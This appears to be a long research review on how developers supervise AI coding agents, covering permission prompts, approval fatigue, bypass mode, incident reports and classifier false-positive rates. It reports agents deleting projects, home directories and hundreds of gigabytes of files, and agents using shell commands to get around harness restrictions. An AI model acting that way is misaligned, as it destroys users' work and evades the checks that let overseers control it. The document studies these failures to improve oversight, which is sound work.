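Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of pull requests that people had written for the same projects, to find out whether reviewers had become more lenient in general. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' work and 37.8% of the human work. By June, the approval rate for human work had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' work was about 10 percentage points higher. The gap was wider in July, but that month had only 207 reviews of human work. General leniency would have raised both rates, so whatever changed was specific to agents.

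### Habituation, justified trust or a backlog

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was usually good and rightly approved more of it, they may have approved code to clear a growing backlog, or they may have become habituated and stopped looking closely. The researchers favour habituation combined with a growing workload, mainly because reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments. They argue that reviewers who had simply come to trust the agents would have approved more but kept inspecting the code as thoroughly. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

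That argument is weaker than it looks, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has nothing to comment on. The share of reviews without approval fell from 72.1% to 57.6%. If reviewers commented on specific lines only when they withheld approval, and always wrote the same number of comments when they did, that fall alone would reduce comments from 1.01 per review to about 0.81, almost exactly the decline that Yu and colleagues observed. Some approvals do come with comments, so this effect can't explain the whole decline, but a large part of it may simply reflect the rise in approvals. The same applies to the link between approvals and comments among individual reviewers.

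Knowing how many comments people wrote on pull requests they didn't approve would help test for habituation. If that number fell, reviewers were probably inspecting less, but if it held steady, the case for habituation would lose most of its support.

Justified trust is a serious alternative explanation. All four main agents received updates in 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a direct measure of code quality as a crucial limitation. They checked whether later pull requests were smaller and found that the typical size had barely changed, but a 50-line change from a better agent can be much easier to approve than one from a worse agent.

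They also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the date. Improving agents would make approvals depend on the date, while habituation would make them depend on how many reviews someone had done. They estimated both effects together for each of 343 reviewers. More experience went with more approvals for 65% of reviewers, and a later date went with more approvals for only 46%. This favours an effect of experience, but experience and date are hard to tell apart for any one person, because both increase with every review and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews.

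If reviewers approve more as they gain experience, that isn't necessarily habituation, either. In some projects the reviewer probably also assigned the agent's work. After 20 attempts she may write clearer instructions and pick tasks that the agent does well, so she gets better code from the same agent. She would then have good reason to approve more of it.

The comparison with human-written code can't separate trust from habituation, because both are specific to agents. The result may also reflect a change in which tasks developers give to agents. If developers started giving agents the simple jobs and kept the difficult ones, approval rates would rise for agents' code and fall for people's, even if reviewers were as strict as before.

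The evidence for a backlog is mixed. Response times more than tripled, as one would expect if reviewers had too much to do, but how long a pull request waited had almost no relation to whether the reviewer approved it. Comparisons between agents are also inconclusive. The rise in approvals was clear only for Copilot, at 9.1 points. For Devin it was 3.8 points, with a margin of error that included zero. Among people who reviewed more than one agent, approvals rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Devin and Codex, which suggests a change in the reviewers, but this comparison included only 75 reviewer-agent pairs.

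Records of what happened to the approved code would be much more informative. If approved changes led to more bugs or reversals as reviewers gained experience, that would point to habituation or haste. If approvals rose and defects didn't, the reviewers had good reason to trust the agents.

### From code review to permission prompts

Yu and colleagues studied code review, where people check a pull request because the work is finished, not because a monitor flagged it as suspicious. The study therefore has no false-positive rate and can't show that false flags made anyone less careful. At most, the results make it more plausible that people check an agent's work less closely after seeing a lot of it.

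Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always review its permission prompts as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code also said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review.

A user who has watched an agent run hundreds of commands without harm has some reason to trust it. Anthropic's own staff had good reason to step in less as Claude Code improved. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. It makes sense to check less as an agent improves when the mistakes are ordinary ones that take a few minutes to fix.

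A good record is much less reassuring when the harm is rare and serious. If a developer has seen 1,000 commands and none was dangerous, a common statistical rule of thumb lets her conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 are. At 50 prompts a day, there could still be a dangerous one every week or two. The calculation also holds only if she examined all 1,000 commands closely enough to know they were harmless, and if future commands resemble them. If she approved most of them without reading, she has learned only that nothing has gone visibly wrong so far. Future commands may also be different, because a web page with hidden instructions can suddenly change what the agent does, however well it has behaved until then.

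## Surveys and interviews with developers who supervise agents

A log can record that a developer approved a command, but not whether she trusted the agent, was in a hurry or never read the prompt. In the summer of 2026, two research teams asked developers directly. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners, turned their answers into a list of options, and presented the list to 115 survey respondents. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about how they review code, approve actions and cope with the work of supervision. The answers mostly concern permission prompts and code review, so they provide little evidence about AI classifiers that block actions on their own.

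### How developers say they handle prompts

Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, 32% said they look only at particular details, such as the file that the request names, and 21% said they approve by default. People could choose several answers. On a separate question, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, so at least 22% claimed close attention without claiming to read carefully. They may watch for a few warning signs, which is a sensible way to handle many similar requests in a row but misses any danger that looks routine.

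Most respondents said their scrutiny depends on the request. They look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (77%) and at requests they did not expect (64%). A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee, P03, worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the requests kept looking alike.

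Developers also review less carefully under deadlines. P18 often approves requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. P08, with three hours left to deliver, would let the agent generate the code, test that it worked and ship it without reading anything. A deadline makes people skip correct warnings as readily as false ones, so a more accurate monitor would not solve this problem.

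### What makes a request acceptable

Nearly all respondents (98%) were more willing to grant an agent read-only access than other kinds. Most were also more willing to grant access when the agent worked in an isolated environment (82%) or when the request had clear limits (81%). Most were less willing to let it delete files (69%) or do something that did not fit the task (67%). Sixty-two percent would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56% would never grant administrator privileges. Developers may not keep to these limits when an agent actually asks for access, as Yan's experiment showed.

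Approvals are also poor evidence of what people want, and Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a preference. This matters for tools that learn from a user's past decisions, such as *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which uses developers' decisions and feedback to adjust when a coding agent asks for input. Suppose a developer approves `git push` 40 times in the week before a release, mostly without looking. If a tool treated those clicks as a preference, it would stop asking, and a month later the agent could publish an unfinished change without a prompt, even though she never chose looser oversight. An explicit "don't ask again" is better evidence of what she wants, though she may click that in the same hurry.

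### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Wu and colleagues asked how often developers approve seven kinds of agent action without close review. Of the careful code reviewers, 61% often approved at least one kind this way, compared with 67% of the other developers. The gap could be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real difference. If the 67% is accurate, the true figure for the careful reviewers could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%.

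The 61% may overstate the problem, because it includes anyone who approves at least one kind of action without close review. For any single kind, the share of all respondents ranged from 21% (reading passwords and other sensitive files) to 36% (using the internet or outside services). Wu and colleagues treat approval without close review as a habit and not necessarily a mistake, since a familiar, low-risk action may not need it.

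Still, many developers keep a safeguard that they don't always use. In the same survey, 63% said they require approval or warnings before risky actions, and 64% said they often approve something without close review. At least 27% of respondents must therefore do both.

Developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line displays of what the agent changed, were more careful about approving four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but it is equally possible that cautious people both inspect diffs and approve actions more carefully.

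The survey also bears on Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users replace approvals with other forms of supervision. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they added safeguards to compensate. But 57% of all respondents said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. The survey can't show whether these are the same developers who approve actions without close review.

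### Aware of incidents but no more cautious

Nearly three-quarters of Wu and colleagues' respondents knew of at least one security or privacy incident, or worrying practice, involving agents. Of these, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none, a group of only 46 people. The odds of doing so were still 2.76 times as high for those who knew of a problem (95% confidence interval, 1.32 to 5.78) after adjustment for how often and how long developers had used agents and where the researchers had recruited them. If the rate among those who knew of none is 43%, the adjusted rate among those who knew of a problem would be about 68%, with a plausible range from 50% to 82%.

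The direction of cause and effect is unknown, so this result may not mean that warning developers about incidents fails to make them more careful. Developers who approve carelessly may have had more incidents themselves. Heavy users may hear of more incidents and face more approval prompts, and the adjustment may account for this only partly, because two daily users can see very different numbers of prompts. Wu and colleagues also suggest that people who know the risks may have shifted their attention from approving actions to watching the agent work.

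The question was broad. One of its examples was agent-written code that contains passwords, and a developer worried about that has more reason to read the code than the prompts. People who know about incidents may also be quicker to admit their own lapses. At least one person, P12 in Salerno and colleagues' interviews, did become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

Developers who work on safety-critical systems, where failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also reported more approval without close review than other developers did for six of the seven kinds of action. Ignorance of the stakes is unlikely to explain this difference.

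### Four reasons to check less

Developers give at least four reasons for reading fewer prompts or turning them off, but only one, annoyance at needless prompts, comes from false positives.

| Reason | What would change if the monitor raised no false alarms |
| :--- | :--- |
| Annoyance at needless prompts | The reason would mostly disappear |
| Wish to leave the agent running unattended | Fewer stops, but one correct prompt would still halt the work |
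| Trust in better models | Little, because the developer already expects the agent to behave |
| Requests that are impossible to understand | Fewer of them, but the rest would be no clearer |

Some developers complained that needless prompts tire them and slow them down. P12 pays attention to each request and approves or rejects it by hand, which "really is exhausting". P17 said that prompts defeat the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". According to Zhong and colleagues, users who turn on bypass mode accept the risk because the alternative is hundreds of prompts per session. These complaints are mainly about the number of requests and the time they take, not distrust of the monitor, so they fit Turan's description of a reviewer who gets tired better than Axelsson's description of a distrustful security officer.

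Developers want some interruptions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. *Hedwig* surveyed 21 experienced users, of whom 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and 2 preferred them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 22% wanted to decide each time rather than give blanket permission.

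Developers' wish to leave agents unattended has little to do with false alarms. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects and asked them to draw how they supervise. The developers treated waiting as a separate stage from monitoring. One used the time to plan the next task, while another did other work or watched YouTube. The researchers also analysed Reddit discussions, in which one developer described planning thoroughly and then letting agents run "for days without interruption". A prompt at two in the morning disrupts someone who works like this just as much when it is justified.

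Developers sometimes supervise agents lightly because the work doesn't seem to need more. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they rarely watched agents in real time. One was content to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype whose design didn't matter, while another read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. The researchers suspect that developers skipped monitoring partly because they gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easy to check afterwards.

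Participant P06 in the study by Salerno and colleagues reported trusting the tools more as they matured, and 32% of the survey respondents said they watch an agent less closely once it has performed reliably. Developers who relax for this reason would do so even under a monitor with perfect precision, and perhaps sooner, because without false alarms they would get fewer reminders that something could go wrong.

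Finally, some requests are hard to judge. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* that most approval prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line, the form that gives the user the least information. That line may not show what Salerno and colleagues' respondents care about, such as whether an action fits the task and stays within limits. P12 once approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did another. Developers have little reason to keep reading prompts that don't help them decide.

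These reasons overlap, even for one person. P03 stopped caring about similar requests and said there were too many to go through. P03 also pays less attention when the agent has proved reliable or runs in a controlled environment. Neither Salerno's team nor Wu's reports how many developers turned on bypass mode because of needless prompts, so their results can't show how much of the loosening of oversight a lower false-positive rate would prevent.

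### The work of supervising

Of Wu and colleagues' respondents, 83% said their workload had fallen with agents, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half of the sample reported both.

The activities people most often found this demanding were understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written (59%), tracking changes across files, sessions or agents (58%) and dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57%). Handling approval requests and other interruptions was also on the list, but not among the top three. Removing every needless prompt would still leave developers with most of the work that tires them.

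Interruptions may affect more than how developers respond to the prompts themselves. Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found approval requests and interruptions more demanding agreed somewhat more, although the correlation was weak (0.22, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Wu and colleagues leave open whether the interruptions lead to these approvals or the reverse. Developers who don't understand the code may find every request about it harder.

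Giving people more to read can lead them to skip some of it, even when none of it is a false alarm. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42% said they sometimes cut short or skip the agent's displayed reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

### What would earn an agent more autonomy

Wu and colleagues asked developers an open question about what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy, and sorted 175 answers into overlapping categories. Developers asked for reliable work in 66% of the answers, visibility into what the agent does and why in 35%, limits such as permissions and protection for sensitive data in 34%, and ways to contain or undo mistakes in 19%. They made at least one of the requests other than reliability in 59% of the answers.

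The desire for fewer prompts did not emerge as a separate category of answer. Some answers about limits even asked for approval checkpoints. Others asked for firm boundaries instead of constant attention. One respondent wanted to set what the agent could touch "without having to supervise every action". These answers suggest that many developers would accept a strict monitor if they could set its limits once and then leave it alone.

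People's preferences and practices also differ on record-keeping. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 58% wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity, but only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they log or audit agent actions, perhaps because their tools make it inconvenient.

### Who answered and how accurately

Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203. Most came from social media posts and referrals, which offered a $6 gift card, and the rest from Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. The researchers removed 122 submissions for faults such as duplicate answers or failed attention checks, and 7 after reading them individually. They removed another 251, all from social media and referrals, because the respondents finished in under 13 minutes.

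The heavy screening was probably necessary, since a small payment attracts bots and careless respondents, but it makes the sample depend a good deal on where the researchers set the time limit. The main results were in the same direction among the 79 Prolific respondents, none of whom the time limit excluded, which is reassuring. The result about incidents is less certain, because some estimates for the social media group were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

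Salerno and colleagues did not pay participants and recruited them through contacts and online communities, so people with strong feelings about permissions may be over-represented. Their survey skipped the permission questions for anyone who had not noticed agents asking for permission. This excluded only eight people, but they could easily have included a developer who always uses bypass mode. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews date from mid-2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

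Self-reports can be wrong even when people are honest. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers believed AI tools had made them faster, although they took 19% longer. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73% said they fully understand what their agents do, while almost half of the interviewees, who had more time to think about it, described only partial understanding or none. People may also be embarrassed to admit that they approve things unread, so the true rates of this may be higher than reported.

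Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a larger survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals conducted in April 2026, found that 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot and that 60% block unapproved system changes. These answers suggest far more caution than Anthropic's records of saved rules and bypass mode, but both could be accurate because survey answers depend heavily on wording. A developer who has allowed every Python command may sincerely say that she never uses autopilot, because she still gets prompts for other things. Researchers could check this by asking volunteers to share their settings files and approval logs along with their answers.

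## Case reports of harm after checks were loosened or switched off

Developers give several reasons for loosening the checks on their agents but say little about what happens afterwards. Public accident reports provide some of this information. People who lose files often describe the settings they were using, what the agent ran and whether they recovered the files. These reports can't show how often loosened checks lead to harm, because people rarely file a report when an agent runs in bypass mode without causing a problem.

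### 290 reports of lost and leaked files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents misusing their access to files. Most (205) came from GitHub, where users report bugs to developers. The others came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The 290 reports cover 13 harnesses, and more than half concern Claude Code (97) or Codex (61). The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

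Only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm, while 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent and 83 describe a weakness without showing that it caused harm. The researchers read 100 reports by hand to develop the labels, had an AI agent label all 290, then reviewed its output and refined the definitions. They don't say how often the agent's labels matched their own.

Among the incidents and attacks with a known outcome, 23% ended in permanent loss of all the data and 17% in permanent loss of some of it, such as work not yet saved in version control. Repairs took substantial effort in 29% of cases, and 31% were easy to undo. Typical accidents are probably milder, since people have little reason to write about a mistake they can reverse with one command.

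The researchers also recorded what had contributed to each report. Many reports have several causes, so the rows below overlap.

| Contributing cause | Reports, out of 290 |
| :--- | :--- |
| Any failure of the harness | 218 |
| A policy, filter or sandbox failed to protect files or blocked legitimate work | 147 |
| A sandbox, in particular, did not fit the work | 41 |
| A fixed policy was too strict or too loose for the task | 130 |
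| Any failure of the model | 168 |
| Any failure of user review | 105 |
| Actions ran with automatic approval | 80 |
| The prompt did not tell the user enough | 31 |

Automatic approval was a factor in 28% of the reports, and user review played no part in 185 of them. On these counts, harm to an agent's user is more likely to come from a failure in the harness than from the user's decision to stop reading prompts.

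Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. The 80 reports show that approval was automatic, but not why. The researchers draw on earlier work on decision fatigue and approval fatigue to explain it, and they don't count how many of the 80 users complained of too many prompts.

### Prompts and sandboxes that got in the way

Some of the 290 reports are complaints about interruptions, and many of those interruptions were caused by bugs. In more than a dozen reports, judging by the study's one-line summaries, the harness kept prompting after the user had told it to stop asking. Users of the Codex extension for the VS Code editor reported 20 to 30 prompts per task in full-access mode, which is supposed to run without prompts. A bug in how Claude Code matched file paths made it ignore saved allow rules, and according to the report, the repeated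 prompts pushed users towards bypass mode. The users had already approved these actions, so the vendors could have removed the extra prompts without making the monitor less strict.

Users may turn off a sandbox even if it never asks them to judge a command. When a command fails inside a sandbox, the harness often offers to run it again outside. Zhong and colleagues say that repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox entirely. Some of the 41 reports of a poor fit instead describe sandboxes that were loose enough for the agent to damage files inside them. But at least seven of the 290 reports describe users who had to turn a sandbox off or work around it to get anything done, and six of the seven concern Codex. One sandbox blocked common tools for running tests, and another blocked the graphics processor needed for machine learning. In several cases the sandbox was broken.

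The users then switched off much more than the part that had caused the trouble. A developer whose tests won't run needs one exception, but the Codex option named in that report turns off both the sandbox and the approval prompts. A developer responding to a false positive on one kind of action can therefore remove the protection against every other kind, even without alert fatigue. Narrower exceptions take more work. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring.

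### From a changed setting to lost files

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a setting meant to stop the agent from deleting files. Zhong and colleagues report that one user turned this setting off so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Their list contains two very similar Cursor reports in which the user also lost a means of recovering the files. In one, the agent also deleted the `.git` folder, which holds a project's saved history. In the other, the agent crashed after the deletions, and the user lost the chat history and the checkpoints needed to restore the files.

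The Cursor user seems to have turned the protection off because it blocked a single job the user wanted done, not because of approval fatigue. An exception for the duplicate files would have been safer, because the agent could then have deleted only those files.

In one report, a user of Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs in the terminal, clicked "allow always" at a prompt during the installation of a software package. The agent then deleted the contents of the home directory, including documents and downloads. The user may have approved far more than they intended. Users have the most reason to choose an option that stops the prompts during routine work such as installing a package.

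Taken together, the reports about Codex on Windows nearly show the whole chain from a faulty check to a loosened one to harm, but no single report shows all of it. Three describe sandbox failures that left users choosing between a tool that didn't work and one with fewer restrictions. In one of them, every command failed with an access error. Another user, whose Codex app was already in full-access mode, reported that the agent had deleted more than 370 GB of files outside the project, and at least eight other people described similar losses. The faulty sandbox may have driven some of these people to full access, but others may have chosen it for convenience or never tried the sandbox.

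Most of the first-hand accounts in the collection have the same gap. People who complain about prompts or sandboxes usually report no lost files, and people who report lost files usually don't say how often the check had interrupted them before they changed it.

A user can also lose files without changing any setting. One person wrote on Reddit that Claude had repeatedly deleted configuration files during programming sessions, and that they had approved every deletion without reading the prompt. The post doesn't establish that false alarms caused this habit, because the user might have approved prompts without reading them from the start.

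### Harm with the checks still on

Other users lost files even with protections on. One Cursor user had enabled protection against file deletion and protection for files outside the project, but the agent ran a deletion command with faulty quotation marks and wiped more than 350 GB from a drive. In 77 of the 290 reports, an agent used shell commands to do something that the harness's rules for its own file tools would have stopped. Users who keep every prompt and protection on may therefore be less safe than they think, which makes it harder to tell how much safety users lose by turning them off.

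Some approval prompts also omit information the user needs. In one Codex report, the prompt showed only the first of several chained commands, so a user who read every word could still have approved a deletion at the end of the line. Zhong and colleagues would probably count this as a failure of user review, even though more careful reading wouldn't have helped.

Permission prompts sometimes prevent harm. One GitHub Copilot user asked the agent to move a file, and the agent proposed deleting the whole folder. The prompt gave the user a chance to stop it. Reports like this are rare in the collection, but they would probably be rare even if prompts worked well, because a user who clicks "no" and loses nothing has little reason to report it.

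### What companies say about their own engineers

Few organisations have described how their staff respond to agent monitors, and most of the accounts come from companies with a product to sell or a policy to defend. Fisher's *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode* gives an unusually frank account from the software company Granola. He describes approving a script, then a run of the script, then a fix and another run. Each request looks safe. After a handful, he approves the next because "the last ten were fine", and he concludes that he is in effect running in bypass mode, except that he has to stay at the keyboard.

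This is a believable account of attention slipping within minutes. The slip can feel reasonable because he had read the earlier requests and found nothing wrong with them. Fisher doesn't describe an accident. He argues that engineers who keep the default prompts are the ones to worry about, which suggests that the danger is a check that only appears to work.

Anthropic's August post claims that permission fatigue was driving Gusto's engineers to bypass the checks, but this is harder to assess. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published the same day, reports instead that Martin Emde of Gusto had seen this fatigue slow the team down. Slower work supports the first link in the argument about over-flagging, while engineers moving to bypass mode would support the third. Neither post reports how many engineers turned the checks off or whether anything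 went wrong when they did.

Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, wanted the speed of bypass mode without its exposure to bad instructions, so he chose auto mode instead. His choice suggests that people drawn to bypass mode may accept a monitor if it rarely stops them.

Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, hated watching over approval prompts, according to Vorwerck, but the company considered skipping permissions too dangerous to allow. The prompts were as annoying there as elsewhere, but they led one engineer, Kai Zhou, to build a prototype of a different monitor, in which a small AI model approved routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. Whether over-flagging leads to disabled oversight may depend a good deal on whether an employer allows bypass mode and whether engineers have a better alternative.

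Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told the technology site The Register that people who approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* also reports his comparison with an emergency room, where a new nurse responds to every alarm, but after weeks of false ones the discipline erodes and eventually someone misses a real emergency. Clubic, a French technology site, says that problems inside Amazon helped persuade the company to favour automated permission policies.

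Brandwine has long experience in security work, but neither account gives figures or describes a case in which a tired reviewer approved something harmful. The hospital alarm counts by Drew and colleagues also can't show whether fatigue led to harm, because they leave out how staff responded.

Brandwine also described a problem unrelated to human fatigue. An agent intent on deleting a database may look for another route if it is told only that it lacks permission. He said Amazon got much better results when it explained that the deletion would disrupt a live service. His account fits the 77 reports of agents getting around restrictions through the shell, and suggests that agents are less likely to look for a workaround when a refusal includes a reason.

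Amazon still uses some human review. It added reviews by senior engineers after internal documents pointed to a "trend of incidents" involving AI-assisted code changes, according to the Wharton School's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said that only one incident had directly involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice an agent took from an outdated internal wiki. The new reviews are consistent with Brandwine's position, because a senior engineer who examines a finished change has more information and fewer decisions to make than someone who approves commands all day.

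### Leaving an AI classifier

Users who turn off a sandbox or delete protection are escaping an automatic block, so some have probably abandoned an AI classifier for the same reason. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the post that introduced the feature, Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier may occasionally block harmless actions. First-hand accounts of people abandoning it over such blocks are hard to find, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Zhong and colleagues' collection ends in March 2026, months before auto mode became the default. Even a few complaints on an issue tracker wouldn't show how common the problem was.

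Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user with a legitimate reason to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Running it herself removes the check from that one action, but if she switches to bypass mode and forgets to switch back, she removes it from everything the agent does for the rest of the session.

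By contrast, the engineers Vorwerck describes leave auto mode when they want closer supervision. Kunsman does so when he works on production infrastructure, and checks each tool call by hand. Kai Zhou does so when Claude Code reviews a colleague's pull request, so that he can read each review before it goes out. Both use auto mode for most of their work. However, Anthropic chose them for a customer story, and would have had little reason to feature an engineer who had given up on the classifier.

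Gusto found at least one classifier denial in about 10% of its sessions since mid-May 2026. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate work, but the figure doesn't distinguish correct denials from mistaken ones. Kunsman said that the classifier was right on the rare occasions when it stopped him, but his account covers only one engineer's sessions. Showing whether wrongful blocks drive people away would require data on which denials were wrong and what those users did next.

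### The missing denominator

Even an accurate count of accidents in bypass mode wouldn't show that bypass mode had caused them. If prompts prevented no harm, sessions without prompts would still produce accidents, roughly in proportion to their share of all sessions. According to Anthropic, about a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, and automatic approval contributed to 28% of Zhong and colleagues' reports. Taken at face value, these similar shares are evidence that switching the prompts off makes almost no difference.

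But the 28% includes reports in which nobody suffered harm. If all 80 cases of automatic approval were among the 158 confirmed incidents, the share would be 51%, and harm would be about three times as likely in a session without prompts. The true share could also be lower than 28%. The comparison is very rough either way, because Anthropic's figure covers one product in 2026, while the reports cover 13 harnesses over two years and count more kinds of automatic approval than bypass mode.

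Case reports can understate or overstate how often harm occurs. A user who turned off every warning may be too embarrassed to tell anyone what happened, or the loss may be so large that the story spreads. Companies also have reasons to publicise successes. Anthropic describes three harmful actions that auto mode stopped inside the company, including an attempt to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (the groups of containers in which its jobs run), but doesn't say how many got through over the same period.

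Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions under two kinds of monitor, manual approval and auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manual approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

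Data on flagged sessions are better than a collection of complaints because they don't depend on a user deciding to report something. But they still lack a count of all sessions, including unflagged ones. If the safety systems also flag sessions in which the classifier blocked a dangerous action, those sessions would add to the auto mode total without adding any harm, which would lower the percentage of auto mode sessions that involved harm.

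The kind of work may differ too. Kunsman approves actions by hand when he works on production systems, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to them. An agent that works on a test copy can't delete rows from a production database, however poor its monitoring. Sessions with manual approval could therefore contain more serious harm because people choose that mode for dangerous work. Anthropic gives no corresponding figure for bypass mode, which turns the prompts off.

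## Benchmark tests of false alarms by automated monitors

A classifier's false alarms are easier to measure than people's reactions to them, because researchers can run the classifier on recorded actions and count its mistakes. Even so, researchers in 2026 reported false-positive rates from under 1% to 88% for AI monitors of agents. Much of this spread comes from differences in which actions they tested, who decided which were harmless, and whether the rate refers to single actions or whole sessions.

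### Auto mode's two-stage check

In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier checks shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes outside the project. It does not check reads, edits inside the project or actions that the user's own narrow allow rules permit. Anthropic exempts project edits because users can review them through version control.

The classifier's first stage is a fast filter that leans towards blocking and gives only a one-word answer. If it flags an action, the same model rereads the same material and reasons about it before giving a final answer. The filter clears most actions, so the slower reasoning seldom runs.

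Anthropic tested the filter alone and then both stages together.

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 10,000 real tool calls from the company's employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

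The reasoning stage receives only the actions that the filter flagged, so it can reduce false positives but not misses. If nearly all of the 10,000 calls were harmless, it released about 810 of the 850 (95%) that the filter had wrongly flagged. It also released about 11% of the dangerous actions that the filter had caught.

If one in every 200 checked actions were dangerous, the reasoning stage would prevent about 800 false blocks over 10,000 actions and let about 5 more dangerous actions through. That is roughly 155 false blocks avoided for each additional miss.

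The 17% figure is imprecise because it comes from about 9 missed actions out of 52, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The 6.6% figure may be an average over several runs, since it doesn't match a whole number of cases out of 52 (3 would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%). Either way, the increase from 6.6% to 17% amounts to only five or six actions. The synthetic tests show the same tradeoff on a much larger sample, but they cover a narrower kind of danger.

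The same method gives an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5% for the 0.4% false-positive rate. This interval is probably too narrow, because tool calls from the same session tend to resemble each other.

### From error rates to a working session

At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a developer whose agent makes 200 harmless calls to the classifier would get 0.8 false blocks on average. The chance of at least one is about 55% (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). With the fast filter alone, she would get about 17 false blocks.

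The 55% figure is correct only if false blocks are independent, which they probably aren't. A classifier that mistakes the company's own storage for an outside service may block every attempt to use that storage. If false blocks came in groups of four, the average would still be 0.8 per session, but only 20% of sessions would have any, and developers in those sessions would face four each.

The calculation also depends on which actions the published rate covers. Anthropic describes the 10,000 as actual tool calls but does not specify whether they include the exempt reads and edits. If 60% of the calls were exempt, the false-positive rate among the actions that the classifier checked would be 1%, not 0.4%. The chance of at least one false block in 200 checked actions would then be 87%.

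For a rough comparison, Gusto had at least one denial, correct or mistaken, in about 10% of sessions. If each checked action independently had a 0.4% chance of being denied, a session would need only about 26 checked actions to have a 10% chance of at least one denial. Gusto's sessions may be that short, or its denials may cluster.

### Who pays for a false block

After a block, the agent normally tries again, and the user sees a prompt only when the session reaches three blocks in a row or twenty in total. If there is no user to ask, the harness ends the process at that point. According to Anthropic's August post, the agent may also ask the user for permission after a single block.

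A false positive in Manual mode makes the user stop to read a prompt, whereas in auto mode it usually leads the agent to try again, which uses some computing time.

A false alarm that doesn't interrupt the user can still cause problems later, and a count of prompts would not include them. Suppose an agent tries to upload a sales report to the company's storage and the classifier wrongly blocks the upload. The agent saves the report on the developer's laptop instead and continues the task. The developer avoids an interruption, but she has to upload the report herself, and if she doesn't notice the change, her colleagues never get it.

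It is also unclear how often the agent recovers. Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds another way after a false block but gives no figure. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tests in which another AI approver blocked a command and its stated reason led the agent to finish the task safely. In one of them, the agent backed up a database and then ran only the part of the update the user wanted. But both blocks were correct. After a false block, there may be no better alternative, because the agent's original action was already right.

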